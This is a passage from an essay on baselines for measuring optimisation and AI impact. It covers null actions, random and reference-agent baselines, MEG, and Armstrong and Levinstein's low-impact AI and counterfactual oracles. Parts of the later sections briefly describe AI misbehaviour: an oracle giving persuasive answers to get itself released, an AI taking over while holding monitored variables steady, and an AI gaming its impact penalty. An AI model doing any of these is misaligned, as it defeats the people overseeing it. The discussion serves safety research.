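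Saying "most ways" requires a measure, because there are infinitely many movements of either kind. Bennett counts two descriptions of movement as the same size if they are equally precise. For example, drifting north-east at 5 miles an hour and drifting south-west at 7 are the same size if both have the same margins of error. In Stayback, he divides the rock-placing movements into a few dozen sorts and pairs each with an "echo", a very similar movement in which, say, the foot misses the rock. Together, the echoes are as large as all the rock-placing movements, but they are only a small part of the movements that let the vehicle fall.

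In *Most Ways I could Move*, Woollard accepts the general approach but not this measure. Descriptions precise enough to match in size would have to be so detailed that no finite list could cover all the rescues. And pairing off two infinite sets does not show that they are the same size in the relevant sense, because one can pair every real number with a different number between 0 and 1.

Woollard instead describes a movement by how far each muscle has lengthened or shortened at every moment. She calculates the distance between two movements from the differences between their records, taken over all the muscles and the whole period. To compare two sets of movements, she counts how many balls of a given small radius are needed to cover each set. One set is larger than the other if it needs more balls at every sufficiently small radius.

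A machine's motor settings may have no obvious scale. Suppose an engine's power rises with the square of the pedal's position. Half of all pedal positions give less than a quarter of full power, but those positions make up only a quarter of the range if we measure by power. So whether "most" settings keep a car below some speed can depend on which scale we use.

Bennett had doubts about his own measure. He compared suing to deprive a poor village of a thousand dollars, telling an accountant not to send the village a thousand dollars by mistake, and not giving the money. His test groups the instruction to the accountant with the lawsuit, because both need fairly specific movements. One might prefer to group it with not giving, since both are ways of keeping one's own money. That would require a space of possible uses of money instead of a space of possible movements, and he could not find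 a general way to construct one.

### Henry and the dust

The usual objection to Bennett concerns a man called Henry in a sealed room full of fine metallic dust. If Henry keeps completely still for two minutes, some dust will settle and close a tiny electric circuit, which will produce some notable result. If he moves at all, the result will not occur. Only one of Henry's possible ways of behaving leads to the result, so on Bennett's account he makes it happen by keeping still, but most people say that he merely allows it.

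Bennett admits that hardly anybody agrees with him about Henry, but he thinks he can explain why. In ordinary cases, keeping still is one of the many ways of not interfering, so people get used to counting it as allowing, and only an odd set-up like the dust separates the two. He then asks us to imagine Henry straining to stay still because he wants the circuit to close. If Henry succeeds, he seems to make it close, whereas if he gives up and lets his body shift, he seems to allow it to stay open.

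This second version of Henry also introduces a rival test, which Bennett develops from the philosopher Alan Donagan: whether the result would have come about if the agent had exercised no agency. An agent who exercises no agency may still move. If Henry has a terrible itch and would move unless he resisted, then staying still is something he does, and Donagan's test agrees with Bennett's. If Henry is slack and comfortable, the tests disagree. Bennett produces the same disagreement in a case that doesn't involve staying still by changing Push. The agent feels the start of a muscle spasm that will shove the vehicle, and could suppress it but lets it happen. This counts as allowing on Donagan's test and as making on Bennett's, and Bennett suspects that few people would be comfortable calling it allowing. The verdicts are reversed in a version of Stayback where the agent keeps still only by suppressing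 a spasm that would have shoved the rock into the vehicle's path. Bennett concludes that people ordinarily use both tests when they think about allowing, and that ordinary thinking has no settled answer when the tests conflict.

Machines make such conflicts common. A hovering drone stays still only because its motors constantly correct its thrust. Cutting the power would make it fall, and most combinations of motor settings would send it somewhere else. The drone therefore makes itself stay in place by Bennett's test and Donagan's, but it is idle by the test of stillness. Bennett's test corresponds roughly to most outputs, Donagan's to no power, and the stillness test to holding position, so a drone's designer cannot choose one signal that counts as doing nothing under all three.

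Neither philosopher supplies a null action that works for every device. Donagan's test picks out a single comparison world, but to apply it to the robot arm we must decide whether the motor controller is part of the agent or its surroundings. The arm sags if the controller is part of the agent, but it may keep holding the vase without a new command if the controller is part of the surroundings. Bennett's test does not pick out a particular alternative, and it gives no answer when neither set of movements is much larger than the other, as with a two-position switch.

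Small sets of outputs cause another problem. Woollard's example is an almost paralysed man who can leave his finger where it is, press it down or press it down further. Either press calls a nurse. Because two of his three options call her, doing so seems to count as an omission under Bennett's test. Woollard thinks a more careful account of which movements are possible would avoid this. For a machine with three commands, the designer has already chosen the possible outputs, and could change the count by adding a fourth.

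### Conventions for particular devices

For many devices, people can still agree on a null action that is good enough. A chat program can return an empty string when nobody is waiting for its answer. A crane with a load in the air can hold its position. A train can apply its brakes, because once stopped it can usually stay where it is while signals keep other trains away. A medical ventilator should carry on at its last setting, because stopping could harm the patient.

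Whether each of these counts as doing nothing depends on the device and its surroundings. The empty string is not neutral if a user has written that they will take a second dose of a drug unless the program objects. Braking to a halt does not work for an aircraft, which must keep moving to stay up. Repeating the last setting suits the ventilator because breathing is a steady cycle, but it sends the robot arm into the ceiling.

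A safe shutdown seems more portable because every device could have one, but defining "safe" requires a ranking of outcomes, and the shutdown may take considerable skill. For an airliner, it might mean flying to the nearest suitable airport and landing. An autopilot measured against that default gets credit for landing safely only if it does so more reliably than the shutdown routine. This comparison is useful to an airline that already has the routine and wants to know what the autopilot adds, but it does not measure how much the autopilot achieves compared with an aircraft that nobody is flying.

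Scores from different devices are therefore hard to compare. If a car scores six bits measured against constant speed and a crane scores five bits measured against holding position, the car's program is not necessarily the stronger optimiser, because the car would have scored only a tenth of a bit with braking as the default. The same problem can arise when one program moves between machines. If the command 00 switches off all the motors, a wheeled robot on level ground stands still but a drone falls, so an engineer who copies the program from one to the other has to choose the null action again.

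## Random behaviour and reference agents as the baseline

One reply to Altair's 2012 question avoided choosing a null action by using random output as the baseline. The commenter imagined an AI in a black box that affects the world only through a one-gigabit network connection, which can carry 2 to the power of a billion different signals each second. The baseline is the distribution over futures that would result if uniform noise replaced the AI's output, making every signal equally likely. For a human, the noise would replace the nerve impulses travelling down the spinal cord.

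The commenter wanted to separate skill from physical power. If the nerves in someone's arm no longer work, no signal from the brain, random or not, can raise it. The comparison world contains the same disability, so the person loses no credit for it. Another commenter pointed out that if the injury is in the brain, noise in the spinal cord could raise the arm although the person can't, so the score depends on where the injury is. The first commenter accepted this, adding that a man in prison is no less intelligent for having less freedom, because the proposal concerns only the signals that leave the brain.

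The separation is only partial. Someone who cannot move scores zero bits, however clever they are, because every signal has the same result and so does at least as well as the one they sent. Someone who controls a single two-way switch can score at most 1 bit per press. But the score does not depend on the size of the stakes. If an engineer connects the same program to a crane that makes all its effects ten times as large, the ranking of the signals stays the same, and so does the score.

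### Where to put the noise

One of Altair's three objections was that many processes, such as forest fires, natural selection and car factories, have no list of outputs to randomise. In a car factory, noise could mean random commands to the welding robots, random orders to suppliers or random heaps of steel at the gate. The commenter replied that nobody can define an optimisation process without saying what its output is, and suggested random genomes for natural selection. They could not at first fit a forest fire into the scheme, and took this as a sign that fires are not usefully seen as optimisers. Altair disagreed, because fires consistently turn forests into burnt forests.

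Altair also asked why all outputs should be treated as equally likely. The commenter answered that making a decision involves pretending that one could take any of the options, so they should start with equal weights. The commenter added that we know the agent took one option with probability 1, which leaves no obvious alternative to equal weights. Altair replied that equal weights are right for someone who knows only that there are n outputs, but that we usually know more, such as that an AI is producing them.

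Choosing signals uniformly at random can make their effects very unequally likely. Data on an ordinary wired network travels in frames, each with a 32-bit check value, and the equipment discards any frame whose check value is wrong. A random frame passes about one time in four billion, so noise on the wire has almost the same effect as silence, and the boxed AI is in practice compared with an idle version of itself. If the baseline instead chooses at random among complete messages before they reach the network card, the card adds the correct check value to each and they all get through.

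The same choice arises with people. Yudkowsky described being driven to an airport by a friend whose individual turns he could not predict. If the route has ten junctions with three exits each, and only one route works, a driver who turns at random has a 1 in 59,049 chance of arriving, so the friend scores about 16 bits. This default randomises the navigation but keeps the friend's ability to drive. A default of random nerve impulses would remove that ability too, and the car would probably not move at all.

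### Destructive noise

Altair's remaining objection, illustrated by the jerking car, was that noise can do a lot of damage. Altair argued that even if most outputs are harmless, the damaging ones usually outnumber the good ones. The commenter thought noise was still the right zero point for measuring skill, since an agent would need some skill to do reliably worse than random. Both points can be true, but a destructive default affects the measurements.

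The commenter's own score was the expected utility of the agent's action minus the average expected utility over all its options. (Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* had already suggested that someone with a utility function might be able to talk about the optimisation in an action or plan.) Doubling every utility doubles this score without changing any preference. Dividing by the average does not help, because the average may be zero or negative, and adding a constant to every utility would change the result. Another commenter proposed dividing by the standard deviation of the options' expected utilities.

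Suppose an agent has four outputs with utilities 0, 0, 4 and 8. Somebody then connects it to a demolition charge, which adds four outputs with a utility of −20 each.

| | Four outputs | Eight outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | 3 | −8.5 |
| Standard deviation | 3.32 | 11.74 |
| Choosing 8, in bits | 2 | 3 |
| Choosing 8, in standard deviations from the mean | 1.51 | 1.41 |
| Choosing 0, in bits | 0 | 1 |
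| Choosing 0, in standard deviations from the mean | −0.90 | 0.72 |

An agent that chooses the 8 does the same thing in both columns, but from the first to the second its score rises in bits and falls in standard deviations. An agent that chooses a 0 picks one of the worst outputs in the first column, but in the second it scores one bit for leaving the explosives alone.

Making the disasters worse doesn't change the bits, which depend only on the ranking, but it greatly changes the score in standard deviations. If the four bad outputs are worth −2,000 instead of −20, choosing 8 scores 1.005 standard deviations and choosing 0 scores 0.997, so the gap between an excellent choice and a mediocre one almost disappears. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the dependence on scale but not the sensitivity to the worst outcome. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* aimed to avoid both. The division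 also produces another shifted and rescaled expected utility, the form that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's theorem leads to.

### The best of N random draws

Another contributor to the LessWrong discussions kept the random draws but estimated their number, N. The contributor assumed that an agent generated N options at random and took the best, then looked for the value of N that made the agent's choice most likely.

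Let u be the chance that a single random option is worse than the chosen one. If the options vary continuously, the probability density for the best of N draws at the chosen option is N × u^(N−1), which is largest when N = −1/ln u. An option that beats 99.9% of random draws therefore gives an N of about 1,000. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same option about 10 bits, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the two methods agree closely for options that beat nearly all random draws.

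An advantage of N is that its estimate has a margin of error, though the margin is wide when the estimate rests on one choice. In this example, every N from about 230 to 2,700 has at least half the likelihood of the best estimate, a range of about 3.5 bits. Short lists cause more trouble. With utilities of 0, 0, 4 and 8, the chance that the best of N draws is the 8 is 1 − (3/4)^N, which keeps rising with N, so an agent that picks the 8 has no finite best estimate. If the agent picks the 4, the best estimate is about 2.2, but it rises to about 5 when the four disasters are added to the list. The method therefore has the same weakness as the random behaviour it draws from, because its result depends on which options are listed.

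The contributor noted that all of this assumes someone can solve the problems with the default distribution. They thought it might work better to describe a system through a series of simpler systems leading up to it, each measured roughly against the outputs of the one before. The baseline would then be another agent instead of noise.

### Random programs

In 2020, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed comparing an agent's policy with policies drawn at random from a prior over programs, in which each extra bit of complexity halves a program's probability. A random program quite often holds a channel at a steady value for long, which noise almost never does, because "always send 00" is a very short program. This baseline therefore contains many simple, regular behaviours, such as holding a position or repeating the last command.

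Kosoy's score, g, starts with the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as the agent. It then subtracts the complexity of the agent's goal and a term for how far the agent's beliefs depart from a standard prior. If the simplest such policy has a complexity of 300 bits, the goal has a complexity of 100 bits and the belief term is 50 bits, then g is 150 bits. Kosoy notes that when the goal and beliefs are held fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's measure, with the policy as the outcome and the prior over programs as the default distribution.

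Without the subtraction, which penalises complex goals, everything would count as a perfect optimiser, because any behaviour is optimal for the goal "do exactly this". Describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing the behaviour, so g is around zero. *PreDCA*, a summary of Kosoy's later alignment proposal, gives the example of a table, which is extremely good at being the exact table it is.

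The later version separates the two parts, though someone still has to draw the agent's boundary first. Its "g-factor" is minus the logarithm of the probability that a random policy, placed inside that boundary, would do at least as well as the agent's own policy. Subtracting the complexity of the utility function from the g-factor measures how much of an agent the program is. For the tidying robot, the comparison world keeps the machine, its owner's plans and the housemate, and changes only the program inside the robot.

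The score also depends on the language the programs are written in. Changing the language changes g by at most a constant, which matters little for an agent with millions of bits but could reverse the order of two agents with similar scores. A related measure in Kosoy's 2023 research agenda, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, has a more awkward problem. According to a comment on the agenda, some very agentic programs may score low because explicit optimisation algorithms can be simple. "Try every plan and keep the best" takes only a few lines of code, so a random draw would find it fairly often. Kosoy's 2020 version deals with part of this by also penalising running time, so that a brute-force search over n bits is penalised about as much as writing out n bits, but an algorithm that was both short and fast would still score low.

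### A chosen agent as the standard

In Mateusz Bagiński's 2024 critique of orderings without numbers, the person measuring chooses the comparison agent directly. This reference agent may always send the null action, but it doesn't have to. We put it in the same environment, with the same distribution over starting states, and calculate how likely each state is at every later time. This gives a default distribution for each time, which we then use in Yudkowsky's formula.

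Chess shows why one might want a baseline other than inaction. Suppose a program wins as White against a certain opponent.

| Who plays White instead | Chance of a win | Score for winning |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so White loses on time | 0 | Infinite |
| A player who picks legal moves at random | 1 in a million | 20 bits |
| A club player | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| Last year's version of the program | 1/2 | 1 bit |

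The idle baseline is useless here because any win scores infinity. The random player gives a finite score, but most of the 20 bits come from things every competent player does. The last row is the better measure for a developer who wants to know whether a year's work has improved the agent. However, scores against different reference agents are not comparable, and a reference agent that is itself a strong optimiser makes everything else look weak.

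Altair's draft notes on optimisation contain a version that replaces neither the agent nor its output. Some systems move up or down an ordering by themselves, and Altair wanted to subtract that drift. Write Ω(x) for the score of state x, and fᵗ(x) for the state that x turns into after time t. The gain along one trajectory is Ω(fᵗ(x)) − Ω(x). Altair averages this gain over a set X of starting states and defines "counterfactual optimization" as the difference:

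Ω_cf(x, t) = [Ω(fᵗ(x)) − Ω(x)] − (the average of Ω(fᵗ(y)) − Ω(y) over every y in X)

If colder coffee ranks higher and a cup left for an hour gains 3 bits on average, then a cup that gains 3 bits scores zero, and one that gains 5 because someone put it in the fridge scores 2. The formula also gives a positive score to a capped bottle that stays full if the average bottle in X loses water.

This baseline represents the optimiser's absence by the same system with a different start, so the result depends on X. If every room in X contains a tidying robot and each robot gains 4 bits, the average is 4 and each robot scores zero. If X covers all possible arrangements of the room's matter, hardly any of them contain a working robot, and the robot gets nearly full credit. The choice of X therefore determines how much of the optimiser the baseline leaves out. Bagiński adds that the subtraction makes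 no difference when comparing agents at a fixed time, since the average is the same for all of them.

### Better than a random guess

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott et al. introduced in 2024, compares two predictions of what an agent will do, rather than two worlds. The first, which serves as the random baseline, gives every action the same probability. The second assumes that the agent is pursuing a particular utility function with some degree of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. MEG is the average log probability of the agent's actual choices under the second prediction minus the average under the first.

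In the mouse example, cheese is equally likely to be on the mouse's left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction also gives that move a probability of 80%, and its average log-probability is −0.50 nats. A uniform guess averages −0.69 nats, so MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats or about 0.28 bits. The table compares this with the average optimisation power of the same mouse, using a mouse that moves at random as the default.

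| What the mouse does | Average optimisation power | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.8 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Moves at random | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| Always runs from the cheese | 0 bits | 1 bit |

MEG is zero for random behaviour, which avoids the older measure's odd zero point. It also gives the maximum score to a mouse that always avoids the cheese, because such consistency is unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott et al. mention that one could give such cases a negative score. Rescaling the utilities does not change the score, because the competence setting adjusts to compensate.

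In one experiment, an agent in a windy grid had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. MEG for the true goal fell as the goal area grew from one square to four, because success became weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. When an algorithm searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, MEG stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so seemed to want only those.

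The MEG score depends heavily on which variables the utility function may refer to. If it may refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the utility function can reward exactly the actions that policy takes. MacDermott et al. therefore treat MEG as the evidence of goals that a set of variables provides, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals.

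That caution answers part of the criticism in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), which argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of the paper's examples, the grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random pursues cheese as well as anything else the mouse could do. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Random behaviour is optimal in both, so a comparison with random behaviour can't detect a goal. A score of zero is correct only as a sign that there is no evidence of a goal, not as a sign that the mouse has none. The paper also argues that the score depends on how one models the agent and its goal, as with the choice of variables in MEG, and this point is harder to answer.

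### Two reference points

A weak agent that tries hard may do no better than a strong agent that hardly tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, complain that earlier measures, MEG among them, confuse the two. They add a second reference agent, which has the same capabilities as the real one and makes full use of them:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full capability − random performance)

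A score of 0 means that the agent performed no better than random, and 1 means that it did as well as its abilities allowed. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model measured a single block when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would have built with that accuracy. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so a random pair averages 15 centimetres. If a model's towers averaged 16.5 centimetres and the simulated ones 17, it would score (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

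Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. The formal definition has the baseline choose actions uniformly at random, but for this task the simulation picks two random blocks and always stacks them, because random text would almost never form a valid command. As with the network frames, someone had to choose the level at which to apply the randomness.

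Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead use an optimal policy as the reference in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes and measured the share of its moves that were optimal. This share fell as the mazes grew larger and more crowded, which could reflect limited ability as easily as a weaker goal.

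Some of their mazes contained a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Another maze had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model collected the key in about two-thirds of runs. Both routes are optimal, so counting optimal moves cannot reveal this preference, and Arghal and colleagues checked for it by running the model in an identical maze without the key. They also trained probes on the model's internal activations and recovered a rough map of the maze and some of the model's planned moves. In their view, behaviour alone cannot establish what an agent is pursuing, whichever policy one compares it with.

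## A switch that might fail: comparing the world with the agent on and off

Baselines that replace the optimiser with a random signal or a reference agent require someone to choose the replacement. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) uses no replacement. Its baseline is the world in which people have built an AI but it fails to start.

The proposed AI is meant to pursue a modest goal, such as filtering spam, without changing much else. Its utility function is U = u − μR, where u rewards progress on the goal, R measures impact, and μ sets how heavily impact is penalised. Because the reward has an upper limit but the penalty does not, the penalty for a huge impact should always outweigh the reward.

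R is defined for an AI that starts only if it receives a signal sent along a wire. The wire runs through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. X is the event that the signal arrives and the AI starts, and not-X is the event that the signal is blocked and the AI stays off. The default distribution is P(world | not-X), the probability of each world given that the signal was blocked, and R measures how far P(world | X) departs from it.

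A blocked signal is an ordinary physical event with ordinary consequences, so predicting what follows it takes the same physics as predicting what follows a successful start. Nobody has to imagine matter vanishing. The two histories part at a definite time and place, and the comparison world keeps the hardware, the makers' plans and everyone's expectations. Nobody has to label a null action either, because the outputs of a machine that never started are whatever a dead machine produces. For the tidying robot, this amounts to standing idle since the day of delivery. (Later proposals reset the baseline while the agent runs.)

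The event is also easier to define than the agent. In the discussion of Armstrong's related post *Acausal trade barriers*, one contributor argued that events are much easier to define than identities. Another replied that the event still has to be the activation of a particular agent, so part of the difficulty of defining the agent remains.

The makers want to use their AI, so they would like the signal to get through almost every time. This does not affect the baseline, because a conditional probability is a ratio:

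P(tidy | not-X) = P(tidy and not-X) / P(not-X)

Suppose the signal fails once in a thousand launches, and the room ends up tidy after one failure in 16. The ratio is (1/16,000)/(1/1,000), or 1/16. If the signal fails once in a billion launches, both probabilities shrink by the same factor and the ratio is still 1/16. But failures will then be too rare for anyone to check the figure by observation, so it has to come from a model of the world.

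### Learning that the signal failed and making it fail

Conditioning on not-X means asking what the world is probably like if we learn that the signal failed. Intervening means cutting the wire ourselves, which Pearl writes as do(not-X). Armstrong and Levinstein use conditional probability for simplicity, but mention in a footnote that some kind of counterfactual supposition may be preferable if what matters is the effects of X and not what X is evidence for.

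Conditioning on not-X and cutting the wire by hand can give different results when the signal's failure has causes that also affect other things. Suppose the gas blocks the signal once in a thousand launches, and a city-wide power cut, which is equally likely, also stops it. The chance of a power cut is then about one half given not-X and zero given X, so an AI that started and did nothing would seem to have prevented a power cut. Cutting the wire by hand leaves the chance of a power cut at one in a thousand, the same as if someone had forced the signal through, so the spurious impact disappears.

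The noisy gas also makes conditioning and intervening give the same answer, provided that only the gas can block the signal and nothing that stirs the gas affects anything else. Experimenters assign treatments by coin toss for the same reason.

*Acausal trade barriers* relies on this property. Two programs reason identically but cannot communicate. One values paperclips and the other values staples, and each can make either one item of the kind it values or ten of the kind the other values. Since they will choose alike, both do better by making ten items for each other. Armstrong then replaces the first program's utility p with p − E(p | not-X), where not-X is the failure of that program's start signal, and does the same for the second. Each program's choice is evidence about the other's, but the signal's failure is not, because it comes from a fluctuation in a gas. The first program would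 therefore get its ten paperclips even if it had never started, so cooperating gives it a utility of 10 − 10 = 0, while making one paperclip gives it 1 − 0 = 1. The same holds for the second program, so both stop cooperating.

### How people react to a failed start

Armstrong and Levinstein admit in another footnote that people who see the AI fail to start are likely to question their probability estimates and try again. If they had heard that the signal fails once in a billion launches, seeing it fail would give them good reason to doubt that figure. The comparison world, where the signal failed, would then soon contain a working AI.

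It is easy to work out how much this matters. Let r be the chance that people restart the AI, and suppose that a restarted AI has the same effects as one that started first time. For any event A,

P(A | X) − P(A | not-X) = (1 − r) × [P(A | the AI runs) − P(A | the AI never runs)].

If r is 0.99, every measured difference is only 1% of the true one. An AI that was certain to take over the world would appear to raise the chance of a takeover by one percentage point.

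Armstrong suggests a repair in *humans get different counterfactuals*. The signal first passes a weaker point, which blocks it 1% of the time, and then the original one, which blocks it with a tiny probability ε. People cannot tell which point failed. If ε is one in a million, they will be about 99.99% sure that it was the weaker one, and a 1% failure gives them no reason to doubt what they believe about the world. It is also likely enough to plan for, so they can commit in advance to leaving the machine off. The AI's baseline is still the world where the second point fails, but people in that world behave as they would if the first had failed. However, one launch in a hundred fails, and the repair works only if people keep their commitment.

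People's reactions also cause trouble in the world with X. If people can see that the AI is running, journalists will write about it and investors may fund imitations, even if it never does anything. To avoid counting this as impact, Armstrong and Levinstein put the AI in a sealed box, which is meant to hide whether the AI is on. The penalty is supposed to restrain it. Armstrong's *Reduced impact AI* describes a room full of tools where the AI can do as it likes for an hour, after which someone overwrites its memory and shakes the room vigorously. Any lasting difference should then come from the AI's decisions rather than its mere existence.

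An AI that nobody can detect is not much use for public tasks such as aiming a laser at an approaching comet. Armstrong therefore exempts the AI's message, O, by comparing P(world | X, O) with P(world | not-X, O). The second expression makes sense only if O can be sent while the AI is off, so he connects the output wire to another noisy gas that produces random messages.

The difference between evidence and intervention matters again here, because correct coordinates from a machine that is supposed to be off are evidence that the AI is running. Suppose the message is 40 bits long, so the gas has about a one in a trillion chance of typing it, and there is a one in a billion chance that a cosmic ray started the AI and that it sent the message. The odds are then about a thousand to one that the AI is running in the world that was meant to exclude it. Armstrong, who credits Daniel Dewey with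 spotting this problem, solves it by conditioning on the gas in particular having typed the message. Setting the message by intervention would also work, since nobody would then infer anything from its content.

### Grouping worlds by what can be measured

Comparing complete worlds one by one still fails. A full description of a world includes whether the AI started, so every world has probability zero either given X or given not-X. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is therefore infinite even if the AI does nothing.

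Armstrong and Levinstein therefore group worlds by the values of a long list of variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They imagine using millions or billions of these. If V is a complete set of values, the penalty is

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not-X)|,

where the maximum is over all possible sets of values. The invented example below has only two variables, each with two values.

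| | Shares up, pressure high | Shares up, pressure low | Shares down, pressure high | Shares down, pressure low | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI never starts | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| The AI filters spam | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| The AI forces share prices up | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only estimates their probabilities. But the list must leave out anything tied too directly to X. The AI's own electricity use, for example, would immediately reveal whether it was on. The county's total use could be included if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

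Taking the maximum can miss a large change when the list is long. Thirty yes-or-no variables divide worlds into about a billion groups. Suppose that without the AI, the future is equally likely to fall in any group in one half of them, and that with the AI, it is equally likely to fall in any group in the other half. No single group's probability changes by more than about two in a billion, so R is nearly zero even though the two sets of possible futures don't overlap. Adding up the changes over all the groups, as Armstrong suggested in an earlier version, *the mathematics of reduced impact*, would detect the shift. The maximum works better against an AI that forces the world into one narrow target, because one group then gains a large probability. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could also work.

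The choice of variables also determines what counts as a big change. Naiff and Goel pass on an argument against measuring change in purely physical terms. If an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, they may noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. A useful list of variables therefore has to reflect what people care about. A powerful enough AI might also take over the world while holding every listed variable steady. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this, and hope that with a long list the AI would be caught before it got that far.

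### Breakfast and the close election

Grouping worlds does not deal with chaos, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob. The election is so close that this vote makes Alice win. The breakfast changed who governs, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't think it should count as a high impact, because many minor events could have changed such a close result.

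Their solution is to compare probabilities instead of outcomes. If the AI cannot foresee the effect of apricots, Alice's chance of winning is the same with either breakfast, say 1/2, and the difference is zero. If the AI can foresee it, her chance is 1 with apricots and 0 with biscuits, so the breakfast has the largest possible impact. The measured impact therefore depends on the predictor's ability.

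It also matters whether we subtract before or after taking probabilities. Suppose a hurricane is equally likely to hit any of 100 stretches of coast, whether or not the AI starts, but starting the AI reshuffles the weather. The hurricane will almost certainly hit different places in the two worlds, so if we estimate the difference between the worlds directly, we will expect a large one. If we first estimate the probability of a hit for each place in each world and then subtract, we get 1/100 − 1/100 = 0 everywhere. *The mathematics of reduced impact* recommends the second method.

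There is a mathematical reason to expect such probabilities to agree. Park's *Causation Beyond Manipulation* examines a butterfly whose flapping leads to a distant tornado weeks later. In an idealised chaotic system, the exact way the butterfly flaps can decide whether the tornado occurs. But after enough time, a tornado follows from about the same share of the possible ways of flapping as of the ways of not flapping, even if the rest of the atmosphere starts in exactly the same state. So the tornado depends on the flap, although flapping does not change its probability. Park contrasts this with a rooster's crow, which goes with a higher probability of sunrise without affecting the sun, as not-X went with a dark city.

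Chaos also makes a single nearest world, like Lewis's, a poor long-term baseline. A month after the two histories diverge, their weather differs, and an exact comparison would count every storm that struck in only one of them as part of a tidying robot's impact. A default distribution over coarse outcomes avoids this.

A commenter on *the mathematics of reduced impact* expected the penalty to backfire. They thought the AI would spread nanotechnology everywhere to cancel butterfly effects and force the world back towards its baseline. This danger is smaller if the penalty is based on differences in probability, because effects the AI cannot predict add nothing to it. But an AI that predicts the weather well enough would still have a reason to interfere.

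### An oracle whose answer sometimes goes unread

An AI has only one first launch, so X and not-X cannot both happen. When a situation recurs, though, an experimenter can run both cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, do this with an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. An oracle rewarded for accuracy may learn to give self-fulfilling answers, or answers that persuade people to release it.

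In their design, a random event E, called an erasure, occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the true value F, compares it with the answer o and pays a reward S(F, o). The rest of the time people do read the answer, but only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero. The scoring rule S, for example −(F − o)², gives the highest expected reward when o is the expected value of F. Since the oracle earns rewards only after erasures, its best answer is E(F | E), the value to expect if nobody reads the answer. (People must not then put the same question to a second oracle, whose answer they would read.)

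Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies whose profits, with no forecast, ranged from 0 to 25. When people read a forecast, the profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle forecast 6, the company made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. They trained a small neural network only on the cases where the forecast was erased. Its error fell to zero in those cases, but not in the cases where people read the forecast. The formula implies that every published forecast is too low by 30% of the original profit, which gives an average squared error of about 19.

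Whether this gap is a fault depends on the purpose of the forecast. The difference of 1.8 between 6 and 7.8 is the oracle's forecasting error, but it is also exactly how much publishing the forecast changed the profit. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that once people have read the forecast, the assumption that they never will is false, so the forecast describes the wrong world. The objection is sound for an investor who wants to know what the company will earn, but the right baseline for measuring the oracle's influence is the world in which nobody reads the forecast.

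A forecast that accounts for its own effect on readers would be 10.5 for this company, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But other questions have several self-fulfilling answers. In one of Heitzig's examples, a founder's company has a 10% chance of success if she is told 10%, and a 90% chance if she is told 90%. Heitzig proposes a fixed rule that returns a set of probabilities, so the oracle has no choice to make. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a separate part of the system chooses among the self-fulfilling answers by explicit criteria that people can audit.

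The baseline is a world where people built the oracle and asked it a question but the answer was erased, rather than a world without oracles. If a company has dismissed its analysts because it relies on the oracle, erasing one answer does not bring them back. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) erases answers only in the model that the oracle uses for planning, so nobody loses an answer, but there are no real erasures to check the model against.

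### Rearranging search results

Experiments on search engines instead compare an algorithm's current behaviour with something else it could do. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) measures how far a company can steer the people who use its algorithm. For each action open to the company, the paper takes the average distance between what people do now and what they would do under that action. Performative power is the largest of these averages. A company with only one possible action would score zero, even if shutting the company down would change millions of lives.

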